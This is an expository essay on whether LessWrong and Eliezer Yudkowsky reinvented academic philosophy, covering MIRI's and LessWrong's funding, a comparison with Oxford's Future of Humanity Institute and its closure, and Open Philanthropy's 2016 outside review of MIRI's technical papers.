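Richard Chappell, then a philosopher at Princeton, restated Yudkowsky's theory as the claim that "right" means something like "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things such as life and happiness. The word has this meaning because the speaker wants these things, or would want them under some idealization. Even if the speaker became a killer tomorrow, murder would still be wrong in today's sense of the word. Chappell objected that, under the theory, two people with different basic values could never really disagree about morality, because each would mean something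 different by "right". He also objected that the theory seemed to guarantee that everyone's most basic values are correct.

LessWrong members answered that human beings have so much in common that real clashes of basic values may be rare. They added that people still have plenty to argue about because nobody knows exactly what their own values imply. Chappell replied that this allowed for superficial mistakes and disagreements but still ruled out fundamental ones. Another member asked what would happen if human values failed to fit together even after endless reflection, since "right" would then refer to nothing.

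Jackson and Pettit's theory faces the same problems, which they discuss at some length. They say that if people never converge, there may be several overlapping moralities, and some apparent moral disagreements will be merely verbal. They consider this a real drawback, but add that on any theory it is an open question whether two people mean the same thing by "right", so the difficulty is not unique to theirs. Their chapter appeared long after the dispute, but it builds on work from the 1990s. Once Yudkowsky had found the view closest to his own, he could have looked up how its defenders handled disagreement, but there is no sign in the exchange that he did.

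Yudkowsky's private vocabulary also hindered discussion with philosophers. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agreed with most of Yudkowsky's *By Which It May Be Judged* but rejected its claim that moral judgment is logic "all the way down". He argued that logic needs starting assumptions and can't by itself make life better than paperclips. He thought those assumptions came from the biology of social animals, a roughly Aristotelian view informed by Darwin. Several of his readers replied that Yudkowsky would agree. They took him to mean that biology explains why humans care about this particular logical standard, while the standard itself is a matter of logic. Pigliucci was not persuaded. Much of the argument was about what Yudkowsky meant by "logic", and established terms might have prevented that confusion.

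### Four complaints about reinvention

People who say that LessWrong reinvents philosophy may be making any of four complaints, and the evidence for them differs.

One criticism is that Yudkowsky failed to give credit. If he really had not read Jackson, he owed him no acknowledgment when he first wrote about metaethics, and he told people the academic names once he knew them. He also credited Tarski, Pearl, Dennett and Drescher. There is little here to suggest dishonesty, though readers of the original essays would still have welcomed the references.

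The charge of wasted effort is harder to judge. Yudkowsky said that inventing was quicker for him, and he was in the best position to know. However, he saved some of that time by leaving work to his readers. Pigliucci and the decision theorists who received his paper had to guess what his terms meant.

The charge of repeating known mistakes is the most serious, because Yudkowsky's metaethics was part of a plan for a machine that might one day be extremely powerful. Muehlhauser made the same point later in 2011 when he asked what would happen if the theory was wrong. Yudkowsky's metaethics partly supports the charge. Philosophers had long asked whether a theory like his leaves room for real moral disagreement, and when Chappell pressed the objection, Yudkowsky's defenders had to devise replies largely from scratch. But philosophers still disagree about whether the objection succeeds, so it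 would be unfair to call the theory a mistake that everyone else had already corrected.

The evidence is strongest for the charge that Yudkowsky overrated his originality. He had written as though naturalistic philosophy hardly existed, and he was unsure whether his favorite kind of explanation appeared in Dennett. Three years later he was much more modest, estimating that most of the Sequences restated standard positions. One member thought the whole community was tempted to think poorly of professional philosophy because that made LessWrong seem more original.

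### Testing the defences

Muehlhauser thought about 95% of philosophy was useless to him, but he needed thousands of hours in the literature before he could skip that part efficiently. Yudkowsky's choice to work out his own positions was therefore reasonable for one person in a hurry. It is also easier to find a position in the literature after working it out yourself, because you know what to look for. But these are better reasons for inventing first than for not reading afterwards. By 2011 Yudkowsky knew which terms to search for, and reading the main objections to a theory takes far less time than building one.

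The defence also works better for Yudkowsky than for LessWrong. A forum with thousands of members can leave the reading to a few people who enjoy it and report back, and Muehlhauser was offering to be one of them.

The defence that existing positions rest on unsuitable premises is strongest where the purpose changes what counts as an answer. Yudkowsky, for example, wanted an explanation of free will that a programmer could turn into an algorithm. The defence is weaker in metaethics, because a theory has the same weak points whatever premises led to it. Chappell's objections concern what Yudkowsky's theory implies, so they have the same force whether he reached it by thinking about AI or about language.

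Muehlhauser himself supplied a third defence, suggesting that it might speak well of LessWrong's methods that its members got so many things right without much contact with Quine's followers. When two people reach the same conclusion separately, each has some reason to be more confident in it. The strength of this defence therefore depends on how separate the two groups were.

Yudkowsky said he had not looked at this part of metaethics until he wanted to speak its language, and there is no particular reason to doubt him. But people also pick up ideas second-hand from books. One member observed that philosophers like Quine were rare before Quine and common after him, and that people rarely remember where they learned an idea or a word. Another had reached many of Yudkowsky's conclusions when young, some of them in primary school, and hadn't heard of Quine until his early twenties. He had been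 reading hard science fiction, Richard Feynman's memoirs and *New Scientist*, and guessed that Yudkowsky had read similar things. He meant this as evidence of independence, but it seems more likely to show that they both got the ideas from a common source.

Yudkowsky also had some direct contact with philosophy. He named Tarski, Peirce and the language theorist Alfred Korzybski as influences, and he had read about Dennett's "intentional stance" before forming his own theories of AI. Drescher, whom he praised as an outsider, had studied under Dennett. Yudkowsky's agreement with philosophers therefore adds little evidence for naturalism in general.

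Moral functionalism is a better test, because popular science books seldom discuss it. But both routes to it started from functionalism about the mind. Jackson and Pettit modeled their theory on it, and Yudkowsky regarded it as the sort of thing programmers find obvious. People who start there and then turn to morality may well reach similar views even if moral functionalism is false. The defence is also awkward for Yudkowsky, because agreement with philosophers is evidence only if philosophers are fairly good at finding the truth, and he had been arguing that they were not.

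### Bensinger's claim that LessWrong does better

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, argued that LessWrong outperforms analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking universities. He left aside who had thought of what first. He thought that some LessWrong members had made surprisingly large advances and that the community as a whole had settled on better views, though he warned philosophers that this would sound crazy.

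Bensinger rejected a popular and flattering explanation of LessWrong's supposed advantage, that its members are willing to call a debate pointless and philosophers are not. Treating a question as merely verbal, or as less deep than it looks, is a form of deflationism, and philosophers do it constantly. Logical positivists, behaviorists and Quineans spent decades arguing that traditional questions were empty, and they dominated the field until the 1980s. Bensinger thought philosophers were right to turn against them, because their arguments against metaphysics had been bad. Philosophers have now written thousands of pages on how to tell a verbal dispute from a real one.

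His own explanation was cultural. LessWrong members like grand theories but criticize them harshly, and nobody finds it strange when someone changes their life because of an argument. Enough members accept Bayesian ideas that they can build on them without defending the basics every time. In academic philosophy, by contrast, a person can become famous for defending a view that colleagues find absurd but cannot easily refute.

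As an example of a blind spot, Bensinger compared the citations of two papers. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter had written one about ten years earlier to introduce philosophers to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Hutter's paper had 96 citations, while a 2010 paper by Jonathan Schaffer on whether wholes are more basic than their parts had 808.

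Ben Levinstein, the philosopher who wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Soares, gave a different explanation of those numbers. Philosophers he knew had looked at Solomonoff induction and been disappointed. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone has to choose a language, and that choice plays the same role as choosing starting probabilities in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. As Levinstein understood it, the method adds only the assumption that the universe is computable. He thought it was a nice way of thinking about the problem of induction but didn't solve it. If he is right, the philosophers who did not cite Hutter may still have understood his work.

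Levinstein read LessWrong fairly regularly and would not generally say that it outperformed his profession, which he saw as a collection of small communities of varying quality. He also thought LessWrong members tended to misunderstand why people defend causal decision theory.

Other commenters objected that Bensinger had chosen his own standard. He expected established LessWrong members to give better answers than philosophers had given in a large 2009 survey, but by "better" he meant closer to the answers he accepted. He replied with a story about a town below a failing dam, where people can spend their last hours evacuating or praying. The test is who survives, whatever anyone thinks of their arguments. But most philosophical questions have no comparable test, so there is no independent way to find out who was right.

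Bensinger still defended LessWrong on better grounds than originality. A community could take nearly all its ideas from others and do well by picking the right ones and acting on them. But its members would then have good reason to find out what others had written.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

One of the sharpest recent critics is Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong member whose ideas about decision theory influenced MIRI. In *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field* (2025), Dai listed the dismissal of academic philosophers among the harmful habits that alignment researchers had picked up from Yudkowsky. Dai also thought Yudkowsky had been too confident in his metaethics. He considered it a bad plan to solve such problems under a deadline and build the answers into an AI while most philosophers still rejected them.

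In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai recalled repeatedly accusing both Yudkowsky and the whole profession of academic philosophy of overconfidence. If philosophy is as difficult as Dai believes, reading more of it will turn up objections more reliably than answers.

One commenter answered Dai with a milder version of the 2011 position. The commenter wrote that academic philosophers are not especially bad at their jobs but historically lacked the right tools, and that theoretical computer science now makes some of their problems tractable. This is more plausible than calling the field sick. It gives researchers a reason to start from computer science, though they could still check their results against what philosophers already know.

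The discussion of Dai's post also covered a change in Yudkowsky's plans. He had moved from planning a machine that acts on human values in general to planning a much narrower one, which might do little more than enforce a ban on dangerous AI. Such a machine would presumably need decision theory but not metaethics. If so, his later plans no longer depended on the work for which he had called the academic theories unsuitable.

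Dai returned to the subject in another post from late 2025, *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*. The title plays on a standard warning to programmers not to invent their own encryption, because they are unlikely to notice its flaws. When a commenter asked what "metaethics" meant here, Dai said it meant the nature of values and morality, and that academics probably used the word the same way. The commenter thought the academic use had gained some extra associations that were mostly confusing.

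## Who paid for the work, and a comparison with an institute inside Oxford

Yudkowsky could write about metaethics before reading Jackson and Pettit partly because nobody who paid his salary required him to read them. MIRI has been funded mainly by donations since 2000, and its donors wanted progress on the dangers of AI, whether or not it appeared in a journal.

### Where MIRI's money came from

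Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the Singularity Institute's first money. Its larger early backers included the Thiel Foundation, the charity of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, which gave $1.6 million in all, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. The institute also earned money from its conference, the Singularity Summit. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page that collects the institute's tax filings, gives its income from programmes as $295,086 in 2012, presumably mostly from the Summit, and $1,203 in 2013, after the institute had sold the Summit.

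| Years | Income | Spending | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | $3.5 million | $2.9 million | Individual donors, the Thiel Foundation, the Summit |
| 2013–2016 | $6.9 million | $5.1 million | Individual donors; a first grant from Open Philanthropy |
| 2017–2019 | $16.4 million | $11.8 million | Open Philanthropy, cryptocurrency investors, smaller donors |
| 2020–2021 | $33.4 million | $14.5 million | Open Philanthropy and two very large cryptocurrency gifts |
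| 2022–2024 | $5.3 million | $18.7 million | Mostly savings from 2021 |

Money was tight for a long time. In 2015, according to Open Philanthropy, MIRI took in $1.6 million ($1.66 million according to its tax filing) and spent $1.65 million. That summer, MIRI's biggest fundraiser to date raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than a third of the year's budget (Soares 2015).

Then Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency investors made MIRI much richer. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 in 2016, the largest grant MIRI had received, according to MIRI (2016). MIRI (2017) reported that by the end of 2017 it also had a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy worth $1.25 million a year and a single donation of $1.01 million. Cryptocurrency made up 42% of contributions in 2017, when prices were soaring, and 23% in 2018. The 2018 fundraiser, helped by a matching campaign run by professional poker players,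 brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, less than a fifth of the $5.1 million MIRI raised that year.

Open Philanthropy gave about $7.7 million more in 2020. The next year, an anonymous investor gave cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15.6 million, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million.

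These gifts lasted a long time. MIRI ran no fundraiser from 2020 to 2024, although it spent at least $3.4 million more than it received in each of the last three of those years, so for a while it did not have to persuade even its donors. In the same period it gave up most of its alignment research and turned to advocacy. A university group on a typical project grant would have needed its funder's approval for such a change.

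When MIRI asked for money again in December 2025, it did not know how many people who had paid for research would also pay for public warnings. It aimed for $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker funded mostly by the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, added $1.6 million. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and then Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave the $10 million. MIRI said these gifts had roughly tripled its reserves.

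MIRI counts 4,813 contributors in its history, but Open Philanthropy, Buterin and the anonymous donor of 2021 gave more than half of the roughly $65 million in the table. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money through their foundation, Good Ventures, so about $26 million of MIRI's funding came from one couple. Donors this large can change their minds about what to fund. *An update from Good Ventures*, a post on the EA Forum, announced that the foundation would stop funding a handful of causes, though these made up less than 5% of its yearly grants.

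### What donors asked for

Academic posts and grants depend on refereed papers, but MIRI only had to convince a few rich donors and several hundred others that its research might make AI less dangerous. A journal article could help, but so could a clear blog post or a long conversation.

Of MIRI's funders, Open Philanthropy behaved most like an academic one. Before the 2016 grant, it paid academics to review some of MIRI's papers, and it made the grant although most of the reviews were unfavourable. It expected to renew its support after two years only if it saw a stronger and more easily checked case that the research was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other good effect. It did not ask for journal publications. It offered the three-year grant in 2017, only a year after the first, at two and a half times the yearly amount.

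Other large donors seem to have asked for less. The only condition MIRI mentioned for the $15.6 million gift was a spending limit of $2.5 million a year until 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund required MIRI to raise an equal sum from other people, which tests whether an organisation has supporters more than whether its research is good.

Smaller donors got budgets, plans and a yearly account of progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations research, forecast how much progress its published work would make in 2018, and MIRI printed his forecasts and his own grades in its review of that year. He had expected "modest" progress in decision theory and judged the result weak to modest. He had also expected modest progress on how an agent can model a world that contains it, and gave that work the lowest grade, "limited". The published work did not exceed his forecast in any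 of the five categories.

Few academics would write so frankly to a funder. But the person in charge assigned these grades himself, and he did not grade the unpublished research, which was a larger share of the total than he had expected. Donors had to take that research on trust, and many did. MIRI had opened its 2018 fundraiser the same day it announced that it would keep most new results private.

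Donors could ask MIRI for more information but could not require it. After the 2025 appeal appeared on the EA Forum, one commenter asked what MIRI's past projects had cost and what they had produced. A MIRI employee replied that people overemphasized its secrecy, and that secrecy was not why it published no complete list of outputs and budgets. According to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, it does publish an accountant's report for every year since 2012. Accountants check how the money was spent and do not assess the value of the research.

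This arrangement let MIRI work for years on problems like logical uncertainty without first finding a discipline to sponsor the work. MIRI could also hire whomever it liked, including people a philosophy department could hardly have employed. In 2018 it hired Edward Kmett, a programmer known for his work on the language Haskell, and by 2021 it was paying him $599,902 a year, over three times Yudkowsky's salary.

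The disadvantage was that the people judging MIRI's work tended to share its assumptions, since those who give money to prevent an AI catastrophe generally think one is fairly likely. Many donors were also close to the organisation. Two large ones, Edwin Evans and Blake Borgeson, sit on its board, and the list of contributors includes Soares and two of the software engineers MIRI hired in 2017. This is probably true of most small charities, and people who know an organisation well may judge it better than strangers do. But a referee who is unconvinced has to write down what is wrong, while an unconvinced donor usually just gives elsewhere, so MIRI could raise millions without hearing the objections of people it had failed to persuade.

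### How LessWrong pays its bills

LessWrong runs on donations too. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs both it and the Alignment Forum. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* puts the next year's needs at about $2 million, mostly for developing LessWrong and related projects, and reports $1,457,155 raised. Lightcone has also spent money on Lighthaven, its events venue in Berkeley.

Donors pay for the forum, so authors and readers don't have to, and it doesn't need to please university libraries. But the organizations involved are few and closely linked. Lightcone wrote the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to decide on its grants, and the fund has supported MIRI. Lightcone also built the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An author could therefore find readers, a job and a funder in one community without ever having to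 explain an idea to a philosopher outside it, though these links don't suggest that anyone interferes with what members post.

### A similar institute inside a university

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was the closest university equivalent to MIRI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. It studied human extinction, the ethics of improving human abilities, decision theory and, increasingly, AI, among other subjects. FHI helped start Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew, and Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at FHI, was also a research associate of MIRI and wrote a paper with Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky on AI systems that let people correct them.

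FHI also began with a gift from a rich man, the IT entrepreneur James Martin. He gave Oxford a very large sum for research on the future, of which FHI received £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's first researchers, recalls that its staff still felt strong pressure to write what other academics would recognise as papers, and that they sometimes worked on less important topics to pay the bills. From 2013 to 2016 the insurance company Amlin gave £0.9 million for a project on risks in the insurance industry, which was useful but, in Sandberg's view, not a natural fit.

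Under this pressure, FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters between November 2005 and July 2007, with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Some of these were written mainly to satisfy a grant, and FHI complained at the time that pursuing academic funding had scattered its efforts.

Open Philanthropy later became FHI's most important funder, giving it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that by then the staff were under much less pressure to publish in the usual places. So the source of the money affected what researchers wrote even when the university stayed the same. FHI's research topics also changed over these years, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to money.

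FHI's record also suggests that academics were not simply uninterested, since editors evidently accepted work on odd questions from people who knew how to write for them. In 2012 the journal *Minds and Machines* published Bostrom's paper on what a very intelligent machine might want, and another by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on keeping such a machine confined. FHI researchers also wrote on moral uncertainty in some of philosophy's most selective journals. The more technical ideas had less success with journals, or perhaps were not submitted to them, and being at Oxford did not give that research an obvious place to publish. Armstrong's 2010 proposal for making a machine indifferent to certain events came out as an FHI technical report, and his paper with the MIRI researchers appeared at a conference workshop.

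### What Oxford gave and what it prevented

Oxford gave FHI access to public money. The European Union paid for FHI's early project on human enhancement, and the European Research Council later awarded €2 million for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty. No public research agency appears on MIRI's list of contributors. FHI could also fund doctoral students, who came from departments as different as law and zoology. The university's name also made strange ideas easier to take seriously. FHI staff spoke in the British parliament, and Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting.

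Unlike most academics, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did not have to teach. Bostrom tried to protect them from distractions, and FHI said in its closing statement that it had wanted to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. FHI used contracts of two or three years and renewed only about 30% of them, because dismissing anyone at Oxford was nearly impossible.

Hiring was harder. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on appointment panels, and Sandberg says FHI could almost never get approval for a senior researcher from a discipline other than philosophy. It also had great difficulty hiring people without a conventional academic career. Yudkowsky would have had no chance, and Kmett probably wouldn't have either. FHI had to keep salaries within Oxford's pay scales.

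Accepting money could be just as slow. One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, donors offered to pay for a larger version of FHI's forecasting project, but the university could not easily accept a grant that would pay outside software engineers. A large part of the £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy was still unspent when FHI closed, because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and later stopped hiring. MIRI had some of the same donors but did not have this trouble spending its money.

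### Why it closed

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, with occasional exceptions. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, but many of the younger researchers then left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg blames FHI's closure on a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Every former member Ough interviewed thought the faculty had meant the restrictions to stifle FHI. In its statement, Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage FHI. The chair of the faculty declined to be interviewed, so nearly all the detail comes from people who had worked at FHI.

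Those people don't blame only Oxford, however. Sandberg admits that FHI neglected university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. Another former member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that FHI had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which was badly received.

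FHI also suffered two scandals. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who planned to give large sums to causes like FHI's, turned out in late 2022 to have defrauded his customers. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. He apologised, and the university suspended him and investigated. That August it told him it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university said the email had nothing to do with the closure. Both scandals came after the hiring freeze, so they can't have started the trouble, though they may have made a rescue harder.

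The dispute was partly about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Donors shared FHI's standard, and once they were paying for most of the research, FHI no longer needed papers to get money. It still needed the goodwill of colleagues who judged work by papers, whereas MIRI never had to satisfy both donors and academic colleagues.

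Some university might have been able to house MIRI's research. A more tactful director might have kept FHI open, and another university might have been more flexible, as might another faculty at Oxford. FHI did discuss moving to the physics faculty. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similarly large questions in the same faculty as FHI, was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024. He describes it as less zany and easier for academics to recognise, which suggests that unusual questions were not the whole problem. FHI's closure also doesn't explain MIRI's choices, since MIRI had already been outside the university for twenty years before the freeze. But FHI's experience makes it plausible that a group with MIRI's habits, such as hiring people without degrees and publishing when it chose, would have had constant trouble inside a philosophy faculty.

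Many of FHI's people had already moved elsewhere. Its AI governance team, once the institute's largest, left in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Leike, who had worked on alignment at FHI, later led research at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. After the closure, Armstrong was running an AI safety start-up and Sandberg had joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. The philosopher Toby Ord stayed at Oxford but moved to the Oxford Martin School, also founded with James Martin's money.

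## The 2016 outside review of MIRI's papers

FHI worked among Oxford philosophers, who judged its work whether or not it wanted them to. Until 2016, academics judged MIRI's work only when it submitted a paper to a conference or journal. That year, before deciding on a grant, Open Philanthropy paid computer scientists to review some of MIRI's research. Many of the reviews are public, as are the forecasts that Soares, then MIRI's executive director, made before he saw them.

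### How Open Philanthropy organised the review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and reviewed five:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on a logical system that can reason about itself.
- *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, on giving probabilities to mathematical statements.
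- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, on making forecasts when the answers may arrive very late.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on approximating the answers to hard computations.
- A new result on "logical induction", which MIRI had not yet written up.

Open Philanthropy asked for the selection to lean towards papers by newer MIRI staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would produce. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who was one of the reviewers.

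Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student, whose names it kept secret. Two of these outsiders read each written paper except the one on HOL, for which Open Philanthropy could find only one person with the right background. MIRI wanted the logical induction result kept confidential, so no outsider read it. MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research would make AI safer.

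The outsiders, much like journal referees, judged whether the results were new, the proofs worked and the authors had used the relevant earlier research. They also estimated how long someone else would need to get the same results. The advisers focused on whether the work would help with AI safety.

Open Philanthropy described none of the reviewers as a philosopher or a cognitive scientist. One reviewer said that making decisions with limited computing power was a popular topic in cognitive science. Philosophers had been writing about logical uncertainty since at least the 1960s. The review can therefore show how well MIRI knew computer science, but it provides little evidence about whether MIRI was reinventing philosophy.

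### A program that checks its own replacement

Suppose a program will replace itself with an improved version only if it has a proof that the new version is safe, and the new version will apply the same rule to its own successor. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logical system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So the program can't prove, within its own logic, that everything its successor proves in that logic will be true.

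Fallenstein and Kumar got around this by having each program assume less than the program that approved it. They built a model of a logic called HOL inside HOL itself. The assumptions concern inaccessible cardinals, which are sizes of infinite set so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove that any exist. If n inaccessible cardinals are enough to prove a statement in the inner copy, then the statement is true in the outer logic as long as n + 1 of them exist. A program that starts by assuming n of them can approve a successor that assumes n − 1, and so on down to zero. Fallenstein and Kumar also wrote software that proves these theorems automatically.

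In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer wrote that they knew of nobody who had previously built such a tower to any chosen height in a general-purpose, computer-checked logic. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like this immediately, though one of them could probably finish it in well under a year. The reviewer thought the paper was exceptionally well written and made good use of earlier research. In the reviewer's view, its main weakness was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

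Two advisers' reviews of this paper are public. Both advisers respected it but doubted that it would make AI safer. They expected advanced AI to reason from evidence and rules of thumb, as people do, and thought such systems would probably never run into Gödel's obstacle. One adviser considered the work about as promising as other safety research, and the other less promising.

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

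A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys a few basic rules. A contradiction has probability 0, for example, and if two statements can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. No computer program can calculate coherent probabilities for every statement of arithmetic. *Inductive Coherence* therefore settles for a program M that improves its estimates in stages. For any statement φ, its estimate at stage n approaches a final probability:

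M(n, φ) → P(φ) as n → ∞

Many useless programs would pass this test, since an estimate can be absurd for a very long time and still end up right. Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore added a harder condition. If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on is an endless list of statements, each of which implies the next, the estimates M(n, φₙ) must also converge, although the program faces a new statement at every stage. To meet this condition, the program's estimates must reflect the logical connections between statements whose truth it has not yet worked out.

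One outside reviewer thought the theorems were correct but not particularly interesting, and saw no reason why someone with limited computing power should care about this condition. The program's running time also grows as an exponential of an exponential, and someone who has to stop it early probably cannot tell how far the current estimate is from the final one. The other outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted a natural example in which the method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not.

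An adviser thought the paper was better written than most conference papers but raised a concern about safety, because a program could meet the condition and still be completely certain of something false today, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time.

### Forecasts with late answers

In online learning, a program makes a series of forecasts and tries to do nearly as well as the best of several rival methods, called experts. If y is the program's forecast at step t, x is what happens, f is an expert's forecast and L measures the cost of an error, the program's regret after T steps is:

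R(T) = Σ L(xₜ, yₜ) − min over experts of Σ L(xₜ, fₜ)

A good program makes the average regret, R(T)/T, shrink towards zero. MIRI was interested in predicting the results of longer and longer computations, where each answer might arrive much later than the last. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor showed that with such delays, no program can guarantee that its average regret will shrink towards zero.

Their example uses coin tosses. Each toss decides a whole run of outcomes, which the program receives only when the run is over, and each run is much longer than the one before. After a long run of heads, the expert that always predicts heads has an excellent record, but its thousands of correct predictions all depend on one toss. A standard method that gives more weight to successful experts counts them as separate evidence, so it will give heads a probability close to 1 in the next run, even though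 the next toss is also fair.

The authors then assumed that one of the experts always makes the best forecast that the evidence so far allows. They described an algorithm whose forecasts eventually match that expert's if the penalty for errors has a certain mathematical form.

This paper got the worst reviews. One outside reviewer wrote that any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher who knew the field would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. This second reviewer found gaps in the proof of Lemma 7, which the main theorem depends on. The proof treated a random quantity as a fixed number and did not show that another quantity revealed nothing about future observations. The reviewer suspected that the authors could repair it with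 considerable effort.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor posted clarifications of the disputed steps, and MIRI added them to the paper. A journal editor would normally have sent the new version back to the reviewer, but Open Philanthropy did not describe a second round of review.

### What the authors had not cited

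The outside reviewers named three areas of earlier research that MIRI had overlooked or described wrongly:

- Learning from delayed feedback. A reviewer of the online learning paper listed nine papers and theses, some of which MIRI had cited. It had missed one by Kent Quanrud and Daniel Khashabi, and had wrongly said that a 2013 paper by Pooria Joulani and two colleagues worked only for delays with a fixed upper limit. The reviewer added that MIRI could have used the field's existing framework instead of inventing its own notation.
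- Language identification. In the 1960s E. Mark Gold studied learners who hear sentences from an unknown language and try to guess its rules, succeeding if they eventually settle on the right answer. A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* would have asked for a comparison with this work if refereeing it for a journal.
- Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be. The paper's other outside reviewer pointed out that related research had already produced ways of assigning probabilities.

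The reviewers pointed out missing citations but did not claim that MIRI had rediscovered known results. The reviewer who listed the work on delays said neither main result had appeared before. The other outside reviewer of the same paper thought its setup was too new to have any earlier literature to build on. Since two specialists disagreed about whether relevant literature existed, it is hard to blame newcomers much for missing some of it.

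Still, the gaps left an adviser unable to tell whether the proof was complicated because the problem required it or because the authors didn't know the standard methods. Soares admitted that their notation was stranger than necessary because "we aren't natives to this subfield". This is evidence that lack of training was one reason MIRI worked apart from academia. By contrast, the HOL paper's reviewer had no complaint about the references. Kumar was a major contributor to HOL, and the paper had already appeared at an academic conference.

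### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was nontrivial but, apart from the HOL paper, unimpressive. Kosoy's draft had received very mixed reviews, which remain private because the draft was unpublished. The advisers thought all the reviewed work together was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They thought a supervised student would do considerably more.

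Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave it $500,000 for one year.

The advisers' doubts about the research's relevance mattered as much as their doubts about its quality. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. The leading AI systems of 2026 were built with deep learning, so this objection looks stronger now than it did in 2016.

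Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making a grant at all. MIRI had drawn attention to the problem of giving machines the right goals when hardly anyone else was working on it, and its staff had spent a lot of time helping with the review. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its own judgement. Christiano had thought about these subjects longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, perhaps because he understood the work better. But he had worked with MIRI, so he was not fully independent.

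### Soares's forecasts

Before the papers went out for review, Open Philanthropy asked Soares how the outside reviewers would react. He gave probabilities for a bad, "meh" or good review.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One meh, one between meh and bad |
| Online learning | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two bad |
| HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | One good |
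| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Not public |

Neither Soares nor Open Philanthropy sorted the reviews into these categories, so the last column is an interpretation. A more generous reader might call both reviews of *Inductive Coherence* "meh".

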